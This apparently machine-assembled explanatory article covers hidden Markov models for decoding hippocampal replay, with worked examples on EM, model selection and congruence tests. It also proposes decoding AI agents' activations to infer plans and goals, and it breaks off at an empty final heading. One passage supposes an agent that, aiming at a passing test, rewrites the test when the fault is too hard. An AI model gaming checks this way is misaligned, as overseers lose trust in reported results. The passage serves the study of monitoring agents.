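# Hidden Markov models as decoders of hidden state: from hippocampal replay to the plans and goals of AI agents

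## What are hippocampal replay, a hidden Markov model and an AI agent's activity trace?

In hippocampal replay, neurons that fired one after another as an animal moved along a route fire in sequence again later, while the animal rests or sleeps. The replay usually takes a small fraction of the time the journey took. Neuroscientists can't see the replayed route directly, so they infer it from the electrical pulses, or spikes, of the few dozen to few hundred neurons they can record. One of their tools is the hidden Markov model, a statistical model of a process that moves through a series of unobserved states and produces a noisy signal in each one.

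People who study AI systems have a similar problem. An AI agent computes a huge number of values during a long task, and if it has a plan or a goal, those values should contain some sign of it. The method that recovers a rat's route might also recover an agent's plan, but so far the link is mostly an analogy. Judging it takes some knowledge of both the neuroscience and the AI.

### Place cells and replay

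The hippocampus is a structure deep in the brain's temporal lobe, and memory depends heavily on it. The patient known as H.M. had severe amnesia after surgeons removed his hippocampus and the tissue next to it. In rats, many hippocampal neurons respond to location, and each tends to fire when the animal is in one particular part of its surroundings. Neuroscientists call such a neuron a place cell, and they call the area where it fires most its place field.

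Comrie, Frank and Kay (2022) point out in *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* that a place field is an average over many runs. A cell's firing can vary a lot from one pass to the next, and on a narrow track many place cells fire more when the rat runs one way than the other. So a spike from a single cell is poor evidence of where the rat is, but the spikes of ninety cells together are much better evidence, and a computer can infer the rat's position from them.

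When a rat stops to eat, groom or sleep, many of the recorded neurons in its hippocampus occasionally fire together for a short period, which is called a population burst. Researchers find these bursts by adding up the spikes of all the neurons and looking for sharp peaks in the total. In *Uncovering temporal structure in hippocampal output patterns*, Maboudi, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) recorded three rats on straight tracks and found that bursts during pauses filled about 2 per cent of the time on the track, or some 17 seconds out of 14 minutes.

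Most of those bursts came with a sharp-wave ripple (or ripple), a brief, fast oscillation in the hippocampus. In rough outline, a volley of input from one region of the hippocampus, CA3, drives large electrical currents in the next region, CA1, which form the sharp wave. The same volley excites CA1's inhibitory neurons, and their interaction with the neurons they inhibit produces the ripple, at 110 to 180 cycles a second in rodents. This account comes from *A consensus statement on detection of hippocampal sharp wave ripples* (Liu, Henin and colleagues, 2022), written by more than thirty specialists. The paper also reports that experimenters choose their own criteria for where a ripple starts and stops. Some laboratories count anything two standard deviations above background activity and others require seven, and published ripple rates, across species, range from 0.01 to more than 10 a second.

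*The content of hippocampal “replay”* (Pfeiffer, 2018) gives the example of a rat on a straight track 1.8 metres long, with 91 of its place cells recorded at once. As the rat runs, the cells fire in the order of their place fields along the track. During one ripple they fire in sequence again, far faster. A decoder turns the spikes in each window of 20 milliseconds into a probability for every position on the track. During the ripple, the decoded positions trace a path right across the track, although the rat stays where it is.

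Neuroscientists took thirteen years to get from the first hint of hippocampal replay to a firm result. *Reactivation, Replay, and Preplay* describes a 1989 experiment in which Pavlides and Winson either let a rat run through a cell's place field or kept it out. The cell's activity in later sleep matched its earlier activity while the rat was awake. Wilson and McNaughton then studied groups of cells in three rats. *Reactivation of hippocampal ensemble memories during sleep* (1994) reported that cells that had fired together during behaviour were more likely to fire together in the sleep that followed than in the sleep beforehand.

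Cells firing together are not enough to show a route, because a route has an order. Lee and Wilson (2002), in *Memory of sequential experience in the hippocampus during slow wave sleep*, showed that sleeping rats' cells also fire in order. The rats ran repeatedly through a fixed series of place fields, and in the slow-wave sleep immediately afterwards the cells fired in the same order, in sequences of four cells or more. They did not do so in the sleep before the run, which links the sequences to the experience. Each sequence lasted about 100 milliseconds, roughly twenty times faster than during the run.

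Replay is activity in which neurons represent a sequence of places or events that is not happening at that moment, usually faster than in life. The definition has to be broad because later findings do not fit well with the name, which suggests a recording of the recent past. Foster and Wilson found that in waking rats the order could be reversed, and this can happen after a single lap of a new track. Karlsson and Frank found rats replaying paths through a different environment from the one they were in. Pfeiffer, who reviews both results, thinks the usual terms fail to capture the variety, but keeps "replay" for simplicity and consistency with earlier papers.

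That definition does not require ripples, though most researchers look for replay only inside ripples or population bursts. Widloski and Foster (2025), in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, built a detector that did not require either. In recordings from three rats searching an arena for chocolate, about 20 per cent of the replays that occurred while the rats consumed a reward had neither a ripple nor a burst, so a search confined to ripples would have missed them.

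Replay also occurs in bats. In *Replay and representation dynamics in the hippocampus of freely flying bats*, Forli, Fan and colleagues (2025) found 2,887 replays in six fruit bats, 71 per cent of which ran forward. A typical replay lasted about a third of a second, and replays of long flights took no longer than replays of short ones. Replay can also be slow, and it can occur outside the hippocampus. *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus*, from July 2026, reports sequences in the striatum, a region involved in learned movements, at speeds from a fifth of normal or less to twenty times normal. Researchers still disagree about what replay is for.

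### The hidden Markov model in words

A camera can record a rat's position during a run, but the position represented during replay has to be inferred from a pattern of activity across many neurons, most of which the electrodes miss. *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay* (Wu and Wei, 2026) puts a typical replay event at 100 to 250 milliseconds, which gives only five to about twelve observations when cut into 20-millisecond slices. A neuron firing ten times a second produces on average one spike in every five slices, so its silence in any one slice is weak evidence about the position being replayed.

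When observations are noisy and each carries little information, a hidden Markov model interprets each one using those around it. *Hidden Markov Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the standard teaching example, which comes from Jason Eisner. A climatologist in the distant future wants to know which days of a long-past summer in Baltimore were hot and which were cold. The weather records are lost, but a man's diary survives, recording how many ice creams he ate each day.

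The weather on each day is the latent state, the unobserved condition that the model infers at each time step. The model has three parts. The starting probabilities give the chance that the series begins in each latent state; in the example, the first day is hot with probability 0.8. The transition matrix is a table of the probabilities of moving from each latent state to any other, or staying in the same one, in one time step; a hot day leads to another hot day with probability 0.6. The emission model gives the probability of each possible observation given the latent state; the diarist eats three ice creams on 40 per cent of hot days and 10 per cent of cold ones.

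The diarist is equally likely to eat two ice creams on a hot day and on a cold day, so an entry of two doesn't by itself help tell which kind of day it was. The days on either side do help, because the transition matrix links each day's weather to the next. With the example's numbers, the probability that the middle day was hot is about 62 per cent if the diarist ate three ice creams on each neighbouring day, and about 54 per cent if the diarist ate one on each. The posterior consists of such probabilities for each latent state, given the observations.

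The shift is small because the weather in this toy summer changes almost at random. A route is far more constrained, since an animal cannot get from one end of a track to the other without passing through the middle. A model with this constraint in its transition matrix can infer much more from neighbouring slices. In replay, the latent state is the place that the neurons represent, and the observations are the spike counts in each slice. The place fields can serve as the emission model, since they give each neuron's expected firing at each place. Efficient algorithms then find the posterior without listing every possible route.

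This is possible because the model assumes that the next latent state depends only on the present one, and that each observation depends only on the latent state at that moment. A running rat violates the first assumption if the latent state is only its place, because where it goes next from the middle of the track also depends on which way it was heading. Modellers can fix this by adding information to the latent state, for instance direction, but they then have to estimate more probabilities from the same few spikes. Whatever the latent state includes, a hidden Markov model will produce a most probable sequence from any data, even pure noise, so a decoded route is not by itself evidence that a replay took place.

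### Agents, activations, plans and goals

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps by acting on something outside itself. Most current agents are built around a large language model. The model produces text, some of which consists of commands, such as to open a file or run a test. Other software carries out each command and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times.

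The language model is a neural network, usually a transformer, that processes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, the network passes a long list of numbers, called a vector, through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector that the network computes at a given layer and step. The most studied activations in a transformer are those of the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. A late layer therefore works on the accumulated outputs of all the layers before it.

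An agent's activity trace is the record of its activations, text and actions during a run. Suppose an agent is repairing a program. Its text might include a comment that the bug is probably in how the program handles dates. Its actions are opening files and running tests. Its activations are the vectors the network computes as it processes each token, and they vastly outnumber everything else in the trace. Ordinary logs keep only the text and actions. Recording activations requires access to the network itself.

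Many machine learning papers call a network's activations "hidden states" because they sit between its input and its output. This is confusing because "hidden" means nearly the opposite in a hidden Markov model. An engineer with access to a network can read its activations exactly, but nobody observes the latent state of a hidden Markov model. It has to be inferred, and the inference can be wrong.

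"Plan" and "goal" have narrower meanings here than in conversation. A plan is a represented sequence of future steps that helps to determine what the agent does. A sequence that is represented in the activations but doesn't influence behaviour is not a plan. A goal is an outcome towards which an agent adjusts its steps when circumstances change. For example, a driver who finds the road closed and looks for another route has abandoned the plan but still has the same goal.

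Goals are harder to infer than plans because different goals can call for the same first steps. Suppose a company asks an agent to get a failing software test to pass. The agent's goal might be a working program or merely a passing test. With either goal, it would start by running the test, reading the error message and opening the file the message points to. Its actions would differ once the fault proved too hard to fix. An agent whose goal is a working program would keep trying or admit failure, while one whose goal is a passing test may rewrite the test. The main reason to decode activations is that they might differ between the two cases well before the actions do.

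In the analogy with replay, spikes correspond to activations, since both are the recorded data. Places correspond to latent steps, which for the repairing agent might be "looking for the fault", "writing a fix" and "checking the result". A replayed route corresponds to a plan.

These links are not equally strong. Spikes and activations are both measurements, though of different kinds. The link between places and latent steps is weaker. A camera can confirm during the run that the decoder puts the rat where it really is, but nobody has a comparable independent check for a step such as "looking for the fault". The link between route and plan is in doubt even for the rat, because a replayed path counts as a plan only if it helps determine where the animal goes, and neuroscientists disagree about how often it does.

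AI developers have long used a training method called experience replay, in which a program stores past experiences and learns from them again later. The shared name could make the analogy between the hippocampus and AI agents look better established than it is. The two kinds of replay are similar enough to compare, and *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus* draws a direct parallel between hippocampal replay and the offline replay in SR-Dyna, a learning algorithm that goes back over states it has already visited. But programmers build this replay in and can look up exactly which experiences it contains, so nobody has to decode it. Its presence in an agent's training is also no evidence that the finished agent runs through future steps while it works.

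## How does a hidden Markov model infer latent states from spike counts?

A hidden Markov model assigns a probability to every combination of route and spikes. Inference works backwards from the spikes that the electrodes recorded to the routes that could have produced them. For a recording of three time slices, or bins, the joint probability of the latent states s₁, s₂, s₃ and the spike counts y₁, y₂, y₃ is

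π(s₁) × e(y₁ | s₁) × a(s₁, s₂) × e(y₂ | s₂) × a(s₂, s₃) × e(y₃ | s₃)

Here π(s₁) is the starting probability of the first latent state, a(i, j) is the transition matrix's probability of moving from state i to state j, and e(y | s) is the emission model's probability of the counts y in latent state s. Each further bin multiplies the product by one transition probability and one emission probability.

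### The emission model

In *A Nonparametric Bayesian Approach to Uncovering Rat Hippocampal Population Codes*, Linderman, Johnson and colleagues (2014) used a Poisson emission model, as most studies in this field do, for 47 cells recorded from one rat. The Poisson distribution describes how many events happen in a fixed time if they occur independently at a steady average rate. If a neuron's average count per bin is λ, the probability of exactly k spikes is λᵏ × exp(−λ) / k!. A neuron that averages one spike per bin is silent in 37 per cent of bins, and one that averages 0.1 is silent in 90 per cent.

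The model then multiplies the probabilities for all the neurons. This assumes that once the latent state is known, one neuron's spikes carry no further information about another's. If two neurons tend to fire together for a reason unrelated to the latent state, the model counts the same evidence twice and its posterior is too confident.

The Poisson distribution has a single parameter, so each neuron needs only one number per latent state, and Maboudi and colleagues chose it for that economy. Real spike counts often vary more than it allows. Linderman and colleagues partly made up for this by treating each firing rate as uncertain, which spreads out the predicted counts. Very short bins may strain the assumption further. Chen, Grosmark and colleagues (2016), in *Uncovering representations of sleep-associated hippocampal ensemble spike activity*, shortened the bins from 250 to 20 milliseconds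 and found that a decoder using place fields became less accurate, while their hidden Markov model held fairly steady. They suggest a failure of the Poisson assumption as one cause, but the position that the neurons represent can also run ahead of the animal's real position, which would have a similar effect. (For data that are not counts, modellers use another emission model, often a Gaussian.)

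### Three places and two spikes

Suppose a track has three places, A, B and C, and the electrodes record three neurons, one for each place. Each neuron fires an average of 1.0 spikes per bin in its own place and 0.1 in each of the others. The three places are equally likely at the start, and the transition matrix is as follows.

| | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| from A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
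| from B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| from C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A usually leads to B, B usually leads to C, and C usually continues into the next bin. In the recording, neuron A fires once in the first bin, no neuron fires in the second, and neuron C fires once in the third.

A decoder without memory decodes each bin separately. In the first bin, a spike from neuron A is ten times as probable at place A as at either other place, so the decoder gives place A a probability of 0.83. In the silent bin, it gives each place a probability of one third, because the average counts of the three neurons add up to 1.2 at every place, which makes the probability of complete silence 0.30 at all of them.

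The hidden Markov model uses the forward-backward algorithm, which goes through the recording once in each direction. The forward pass carries along a running value for each place:

αₜ(j) = e(yₜ | j) × Σᵢ αₜ₋₁(i) × a(i, j)

The sum covers every way of reaching place j from the previous bin, and the emission term weights the result by how probable the current spikes are at j. After the first bin, the probabilities are 0.83 for A and 0.08 each for B and C. The chance of being at B in the second bin is therefore 0.83 × 0.8 plus two contributions of 0.08 × 0.1, or 0.68. The second bin is silent, and silence is equally probable at every place, so the emission term doesn't change this probability.

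The backward pass works out how probable the later spikes are from each place:

βₜ(i) = Σⱼ a(i, j) × e(yₜ₊₁ | j) × βₜ₊₁(j)

The backward pass starts from β = 1 in the last bin. In the second bin, leaving out a factor that all three places share, β is 0.19 for A and 0.82 for B and C. Multiplying the forward and backward values for each place and rescaling the products to sum to 1 gives the posterior: 0.03 for A, 0.74 for B and 0.23 for C. The later spike from neuron C makes A much less likely but doesn't help separate B from C, because B and C are equally likely to lead to C.

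The next table gives the probabilities for the silent bin under these calculations and two variations.

| Calculation for the silent bin | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Past spikes only | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Past and future spikes | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Past and future, with A usually leading to C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Past and future, with the spikes in reverse order | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.74 |

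Neuron B never fires in this recording. The model infers state B in the silent bin because, under the transition matrix, A usually leads to C through B. If the first row of the matrix is the same as the other two, so that A usually leads straight to C, the same spikes give C a probability of 0.80 in the silent bin and B a probability of 0.10.

Filling gaps in this way is the method's main strength, and it matters most when spikes are scarce. *A hidden Markov model for decoding and the analysis of replay* (Box, Jones and Whiteley, 2016) compared a hidden Markov model with a memoryless decoder on rat data. The hidden Markov model could locate the animal more accurately than the memoryless decoder when the bins were short and few neurons were recorded.

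This is also how the method can infer a sequence that is not in the data. Suppose neuron A fires once and two silent bins follow. The most probable route still covers the entire track, from A to B to C, and the model gives that whole route a probability of 0.53 based on a single spike and two silent bins.

The forward pass also gives the likelihood, the probability of all the recorded spikes summed over every possible route. The likelihood is 0.0083 for the original recording. For the same spikes in reverse order, with neuron C first and neuron A last, it is 0.0021, about four times lower. A memoryless decoder would assign both orders the same likelihood. The likelihood from the forward pass is useful in a search for replay because it depends on the order of the spikes.

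But a matrix that favours one direction decodes the other badly. For the reversed spikes, the model's most probable route stays at C for two bins and then jumps to A. The model assigns a probability of only 0.04 to the true route, C, B, A. Waking rats also replay routes backwards, so a researcher who builds the transition matrix by hand has to allow for both directions.

### The single most probable route

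Three places over three bins allow 27 routes, few enough to check by hand, but thirty latent states over ten bins allow about 590 trillion. The forward pass avoids listing them because it needs only the running value for each state, so the larger problem takes roughly 8,000 multiplications by transition probabilities.

The Viterbi algorithm uses the same shortcut to find the single most probable route. It replaces the sum in the forward pass with a maximum, so for each latent state in each bin it keeps only the most probable route there and records the previous state. At the last bin, it picks the final state with the most probable route and traces the recorded states back. In the example, it returns A, B, C, which has a probability of 0.70. The next most probable route is A, C, C, at 0.09.

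The Viterbi route can include a state that isn't the most probable one in its time bin. For example, three possible routes might have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, with the first passing through B in the second bin and the other two passing through C. The Viterbi algorithm returns the first route, but the posterior probability of C in that bin is 0.6. Both results are correct, because the algorithm finds the most probable whole route, while the posterior gives the probability of each state in a single bin. Joining the most probable state from each bin may produce a route with a step that the transition matrix forbids.

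For replay, the posterior has the advantage of showing uncertainty, whereas a Viterbi route looks equally definite whether its probability is 0.70 or 0.07. Box and colleagues make a related criticism of replay studies that decode one best trajectory and test only that. Their method scores a trajectory by its probability under the full posterior.

### Fitting the model to data

In the example, the firing rates and transitions were known in advance. With a running animal, place fields can supply the rates. Without position data, both the rates and the transition matrix have to be estimated from the spikes. This is circular, because estimating the rates well requires knowing which latent state each bin belongs to, and inferring the states requires the rates.

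Expectation-maximisation (EM) is the usual way to estimate the model's parameters. It starts from a guess and improves it in rounds. In the expectation step, the forward-backward algorithm uses the current guess to compute the posterior over latent states in every bin and the probability of each move between neighbouring bins. The maximisation step then re-estimates the parameters as if those probabilities were fractional observations. A neuron's new rate in a latent state is its average spike count across bins, weighted by the posterior probability of that state in each bin. The new transition probability from state i to state j is the expected number of moves from i to j divided by the expected number of moves out of i, counting a stay at i as a move.

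One round on the three-bin recording lowers neuron A's rate at place A from 1.0 to 0.96 and sets neuron B's rate to zero at every place, because neuron B never fired. A single spike from neuron B in a later recording would then have a probability of zero under every route. Maboudi and colleagues prevented this by keeping every rate at or above 0.001 spikes per 20-millisecond bin, or one spike every 20 seconds.

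Each round of EM raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the process can stop at a local optimum, where no small change to the parameters improves the fit even though a quite different set would fit better. The result therefore depends on the starting guess. In an extreme case, if all latent states start with the same firing rates and all transition probabilities are equal, the expectation step cannot distinguish the states, the maximisation step gives them identical rates again, and further rounds do not improve the fit. Researchers usually run EM from many random starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood.

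The fitting method can also affect how well the model predicts new data. Linderman and colleagues simulated ten data sets and fitted a model with the correct number of latent states to each, once by random sampling from the possible parameters and once by a faster approximation called variational Bayes. The sampled version predicted new data better in all ten cases, although the assumptions about firing rates were also set differently in the two versions.

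The numbering of learned latent states is arbitrary. Swapping states 4 and 9 in the rates, transitions and starting probabilities leaves the likelihood unchanged, so a model with 30 latent states has more than 10³² equivalent versions. Box and colleagues removed the ambiguity by numbering the states in order of their first appearance in the recording. Maboudi and colleagues reordered theirs for display, beginning with the most probable starting state and adding others by their most probable transitions. Such an ordering makes almost any transition matrix look somewhat sequential, so their comparison with models of scrambled data matters more than how the matrix looks.

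Researchers cannot tell what a state means from its number, however the states are numbered. They can learn that state 4 corresponds to the middle of the track only by comparing it with the animal's position.

### How many latent states?

EM requires the number of latent states to be set in advance. If there are too few, a single state has to represent several firing patterns. If there are too many, the data may not determine the parameters, according to *Model Order Selection for Overparameterized Hidden Markov Models* (2026), because the same patterns can be divided among the extra states in more than one way.

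The likelihood of the data used for fitting can't determine the number of states, since a larger model can always fit at least as well as a smaller one. One remedy is to fit the model to part of the data and compute the likelihood of the rest. An extra state that has only captured noise won't improve that likelihood. This takes a lot of computing, because each candidate number of states needs several fits.

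Other remedies penalise the size of the model directly. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is −2 log L + p log T, where L is the model's highest likelihood, p is the number of parameters and T is the number of bins. The researcher picks the model with the lowest value. The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, replaces the second term with 2p, which is a lighter penalty unless the recording has fewer than eight bins.

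Replay models have many parameters for the available data. A model with 100 neurons and 30 latent states has 3,000 firing rates, 870 free transition probabilities and 29 free starting probabilities. A thirty-first state adds 161 parameters. An average track session of Maboudi and colleagues contains 17 seconds of bursts, or about 850 bins. To justify the extra state, the log-likelihood would have to rise by 161 under AIC and by roughly 540 under BIC.

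Studies of these criteria seem to contradict each other. *Conflict and Computation on Wikipedia* (2015) simulated data from a model with eight latent states and found that both criteria tended to choose too few. BIC chose far fewer than eight, while AIC chose eight nearly half the time. But *Hidden Markov Models for Multivariate Panel Data* (2024) found that both tended to choose too many.

*Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (Pohle, Langrock and colleagues, 2017) offers an explanation that fits both results. AIC and BIC assume that one of the candidate models is true, or nearly so. If one is, as in the simulation with eight states, a heavy penalty can leave out real states when data are limited. If none of them is true, extra states account for whatever the model leaves out, such as outliers, gradual changes over time or differences between animals. Pohle and colleagues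 simulated seven such complications to show how this happens. Real neurons surely have several of them, so a count of 40 latent states is weak evidence that the hippocampus has 40 distinct states. Pohle and colleagues doubt that any formal criterion is reliable in every case, and advise researchers to also consider the study's purpose, expert knowledge and how well the model fits.

A third approach lets the data determine how many states the model uses. Linderman and colleagues used a hierarchical Dirichlet process, a prior that allows unlimited latent states but makes most of them rare. It divides probability among the states like pieces broken from a stick. The first state takes a random fraction, the second takes a random fraction of what remains, and so on, so later states tend to get less. These pieces set how common each state is overall, and each row of the transition matrix is a random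 variation on them.

The rat foraged in a round arena about 120 centimetres across, and its running was divided into 250-millisecond bins. The model used about 125 latent states, of which 77 accounted for 95 per cent of the bins. The number of states depended strongly on the prior for the firing rates, and reasonable-looking rates set by hand could give far fewer. But the error in the decoded position, about 9 centimetres, hardly depended on the number of states.

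Maboudi and colleagues arbitrarily chose 30 latent states, but their results barely changed with anywhere from 20 to 100. Chen and colleagues inferred the number from the data and got 33 to 37 latent states for one recording of a running rat and 46 to 53 for another. So the exact number seems to matter little for decoding position. It would matter much more if a researcher wanted to treat each latent state as a real unit, such as one step in a plan.

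### Can the data settle the parameters at all?

Two different models might produce exactly the same distribution of spike counts, in which case even unlimited data and a perfect fitting method couldn't distinguish them. Statisticians call a model identifiable if this can't happen, except when the two models differ only in how their latent states are numbered.

Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, proved that the distribution of three consecutive observations determines the model's parameters if the number of latent states is known and two conditions hold. The transition matrix must have full rank, which means that no row is a weighted combination of the others. The emission distributions must also be linearly independent, which means that no state's distribution of counts is a weighted combination of the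 other states' distributions. This result is encouraging for replay, where an event may last only five to twelve bins, but the proof assumes that the process has settled into its long-run averages, which may not be true of short bursts.

Alexandrovich, Holzmann and Leister (2014), in *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov models*, weakened the second condition to require only that the emission distributions differ from one another. The number of latent states is then identifiable too, but the proof uses longer sequences, with 61 consecutive observations for a stationary process with 30 latent states.

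Both theorems require full rank, which the three-place example lacks because its rows for B and C are identical. As a result, two blended states can take the place of B and C. One produces B's pattern of spikes in 95 per cent of bins and C's in the other 5 per cent, and the other does the reverse. With suitable changes to the starting probabilities and to the transitions into the blended states, the new model produces exactly the same distribution of spikes as the original, so we could not distinguish the two models from a recording of any length.

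In this example, assuming Poisson emissions rules out the blended model, because a blend of two different Poisson distributions is not itself Poisson. But the data alone can't rule it out, and real neurons follow the assumption only roughly. A model that is identifiable in theory might also be poorly determined by 17 seconds of bursts.

### How long does a latent state last?

The Markov assumption also determines how the durations of a latent state are distributed. If the chance of staying in a state is p in every bin, the chance of staying exactly d bins is pᵈ⁻¹ × (1 − p), a geometric distribution. For any value of p, the most likely stay is one bin, and each longer stay is less likely than the one before. At C in the example, p is 0.8, so the average stay is five bins and the probability of a one-bin stay is 0.20. A rat crossing part of a track at a steady speed doesn't fit this distribution,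 because it takes about the same number of bins each time.

EM can partly get around the restriction if the model has spare latent states. Two copies of C in a row, with the same firing rates, can make a stay of two or three bins more likely than a stay of one. The fit improves, but two latent states then stand for one place. Pohle and colleagues included non-geometric durations among the complications they simulated, and such durations are one more reason the number of states can come out too high.

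A semi-Markov model addresses the problem directly by giving each latent state its own distribution of durations and using the transition matrix only for moves to a different state. The forward pass must then track when the current state began as well as which state preceded it, so the computation grows with the longest duration allowed. A simpler option is a "sticky" model, which keeps the geometric distribution of durations but uses a prior that favours remaining in the same state. Linderman and colleagues found that their most common latent states had a strong tendency to persist, and they mention preliminary signs that such changes to the model help.

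The gain may be small for hippocampal data. *Disentangled Sticky Hierarchical Dirichlet Process Hidden Markov Model* (2020) introduced a model that separates a state's tendency to persist from how it moves to other states, and tested it on about an hour of recordings from 100 neurons in an awake rat exploring a box. It predicted held-out spikes only slightly better than an ordinary sticky model. A replay event of ten bins, by contrast, cuts off its first and last stays, so it contains few complete durations from which a semi-Markov model could learn.

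## Can replay be found without first watching the animal's behaviour?

Researchers looking for replay usually record neurons while the animal runs, measure the place fields, and use them to decode later bursts of activity. But they can also learn the latent states from the bursts alone. This second method matters more for AI, because nobody has a map of an agent's goals to start from.

Hidden Markov models fitted only to bursts of neural activity pick out ordered sequences, but researchers have still needed a record of behaviour to find out what those sequences represent.

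### Decoding with place fields

Maboudi and colleagues used the usual method as a benchmark for their own. They measured place fields while the rats ran faster than 10 centimetres a second, then decoded each 20-millisecond bin of a burst separately, assuming beforehand that all positions were equally likely. Any sequence in the output therefore has to come from the spikes, not from a transition matrix.

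In a plot of decoded position against time, a replayed run along the track should appear as a diagonal streak. The team tried 35,000 straight lines on each burst and scored each line by the average probability within 3 centimetres of it. The burst's score was the highest of these. To see what chance alone would give, they used a shuffle, which deliberately scrambles the data to destroy one kind of structure. They shifted the probabilities in each bin along the track by a random amount and scored the result, repeating this 5,000 times. A burst counted as replay if its real score beat 99 per cent of the shuffled ones. Of the 1,883 bursts, 1,064 (57 per cent) met this criterion.

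The method needs a lot of behavioural data. The rats ran for about 35 per cent of each session, or some four minutes, and estimating the place fields used all of it. The method can also find only replay that matches the researcher's template. A straight line represents a path at constant speed in one direction, and the place fields describe only the track on which the experimenters measured them, so a perfect replay of some other maze would probably look like noise.

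Box and colleagues tied latent states less strictly to exact positions. Each state in their model has its own firing rates and a blurred region of the maze, so position is a second kind of observation alongside the spikes. The states are coarse, and with at most 19 neurons, seven were enough for a linear track and eight for a T-shaped maze.

Their test for replay needs no shuffling. They take a stretch of path that the rat really ran, such as a turn into a resting place, and compute a ratio for each moment of later rest:

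Ω = P(path | spikes) / P(path)

If Ω is 20, the path is 20 times as probable given the spikes as it is under the model without them. Following a convention from statistics, the team took 20 as strong evidence and 150 as very strong. To look for faster replay, they divided the resting spikes into shorter time bins, so that a path that took four seconds to run could match one second of rest. They also checked that the transitions learned during running helped describe the spikes at rest.

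With a threshold of 20, they found 326 replays after the linear track and 1,398 after the T-maze. About half coincided with a ripple, far more than when they moved the events to random times. That share hardly changed as they raised the threshold. If many of the events had been false positives, a stricter threshold should have raised the share, because false positives should fall mostly outside ripples. This argument is reasonable but indirect. The method still requires position data, both to fit the model and to supply the paths.

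### Learning latent states from bursts alone

Maboudi and colleagues fitted a model with 30 latent states to the bursts alone, without position data, for each of 18 sessions on the straight tracks. They left out bursts that occurred while the rat was moving, and any with fewer than four bins or fewer than four active excitatory neurons.

Groups of neurons tend to fire together, so a model like this could fit the bursts fairly well even if they contained no sequences. The team therefore tested it on held-out bursts and on two shuffled versions of them. One shuffle shifted each neuron's spikes in time independently, which broke up the groups. The other rearranged whole time bins within a burst, which kept the groups but destroyed their order. The real bursts had a higher likelihood under the model than either shuffled version, so the model had learned something about order.

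If bursts trace paths along a track, each latent state should lead to only a few others. The team measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if a state is equally likely to lead to every state and 1 if it always leads to the same one. Models fitted to real bursts had higher values, meaning sparser transitions, than models fitted to shuffled bursts.

In the paper's published peer reviews, one reviewer thought these differences looked very small. Maboudi and colleagues replied that their shuffles worked within each burst and so left much of the sparsity in place. Another reviewer was concerned that one of the three rats seemed to show no difference between real and shuffled data. The team answered that this rat had fewer bursts, and that its transition matrices were still sparser than the shuffled ones.

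The number of bursts explained 96 per cent of the variation in model quality between sessions (R² = 0.96), where quality means how much better the model predicted held-out bursts than shuffled ones. Quality explained only 17 per cent of the variation in how well the method detected replay. Still, a session with few bursts gives the model little to learn from, whereas place-field decoding can use all the data recorded while the animal runs.

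### Naming the latent states

To find out what the latent states stood for, Maboudi and colleagues used the model fitted to bursts to decode the spikes from running, now in 100-millisecond bins. They then matched the posterior in each bin with the rat's recorded position. This gave each latent state something like a place field, showing how probable each position was given that state. Most of these fields covered a small part of the track, and together they covered all of it.

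The team could then decode new runs into latent states, and the states into positions. In an example session, the median error was 5 centimetres, compared with 47 when they scrambled the positions used to build the map. Ordinary place-field decoding was slightly more accurate, possibly because the bursts leave out some of the spatial information present during running, or because there were too few bursts.

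This result is impressive because the bursts in an average session add up to only 17 seconds, and the rats were standing still during all of them. But finding the match required a camera to record the rats' position and a researcher who chose to compare the states with it. Maboudi and colleagues told the reviewers that the states match locations only because the task is organised around location, and that in another task the states might match time or sound frequency.

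Even when a latent state matches a location well, it could represent something else that happens there. If a rat always drinks at one end of a track, a latent state that matches that end could represent the place or the drink. Latent states learned from an AI agent's activations would have the same problem.

### The congruence test

A model fitted to bursts can also help decide which bursts are replay. Maboudi and colleagues did this by measuring congruence, which is how well a burst fits the sequences the model has learned, compared with versions of the model whose transitions are scrambled. The test has five steps:

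1. Divide the bursts at random into five groups and fit the model to four of them.
2. Use the forward pass to compute the likelihood of each burst in the fifth group.
3. In each row of the transition matrix, shuffle the probabilities of moving to other latent states. Leave the probability of staying put and all the firing rates as they are.
4. Compute the burst's likelihood again with the shuffled matrix, and repeat for 5,000 shuffles.
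5. Count how many shuffled matrices give the burst a higher likelihood than the real one does. If very few do, the burst is congruent.

The procedure repeats until each group has served as the fifth. Step 3 leaves the probability of staying in the same state unchanged because a burst can remain in one latent state for many bins. If the shuffle moved those probabilities too, such a burst could pass the test without containing a sequence.

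The three-place example used earlier, in which A usually leads to B and B to C, is small enough to work through because its matrix has only three distinct shuffles. The table gives the likelihood of two short bursts under each version of the matrix.

| Transition matrix | Neurons A, B and C fire in turn | A fires, then silence, then C fires |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0063 | 0.0083 |
| Shuffled so that A usually leads to C | 0.0017 | 0.0090 |
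| Shuffled so that B usually leads to A | 0.0016 | 0.0032 |
| Both changes | 0.0010 | 0.0083 |

When all three neurons fire in turn, the likelihood under the original matrix is at least 3.7 times as high as under any shuffled matrix. When neuron B is silent, one shuffled matrix gives a higher likelihood than the original and another gives the same likelihood, so the burst is not congruent, even though the most probable route through it is still A, B, C. The test therefore gives some protection against sequences that come from the transition matrix rather than the spikes.

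One reviewer noticed that the decoded sequences in the paper's examples looked much the same after the transitions were shuffled, and suspected that the firing rates mostly determined the sequences. Maboudi and colleagues agreed that the shuffle preserves much of the structure, and said they designed it that way to test order alone. That seems fair, but it means a smooth-looking route through the latent states is poor evidence that the learned transitions matter. Another reviewer pointed out that the results depend on which shuffle the researchers choose, a problem that place-field decoding shares.

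### How well do the two methods agree?

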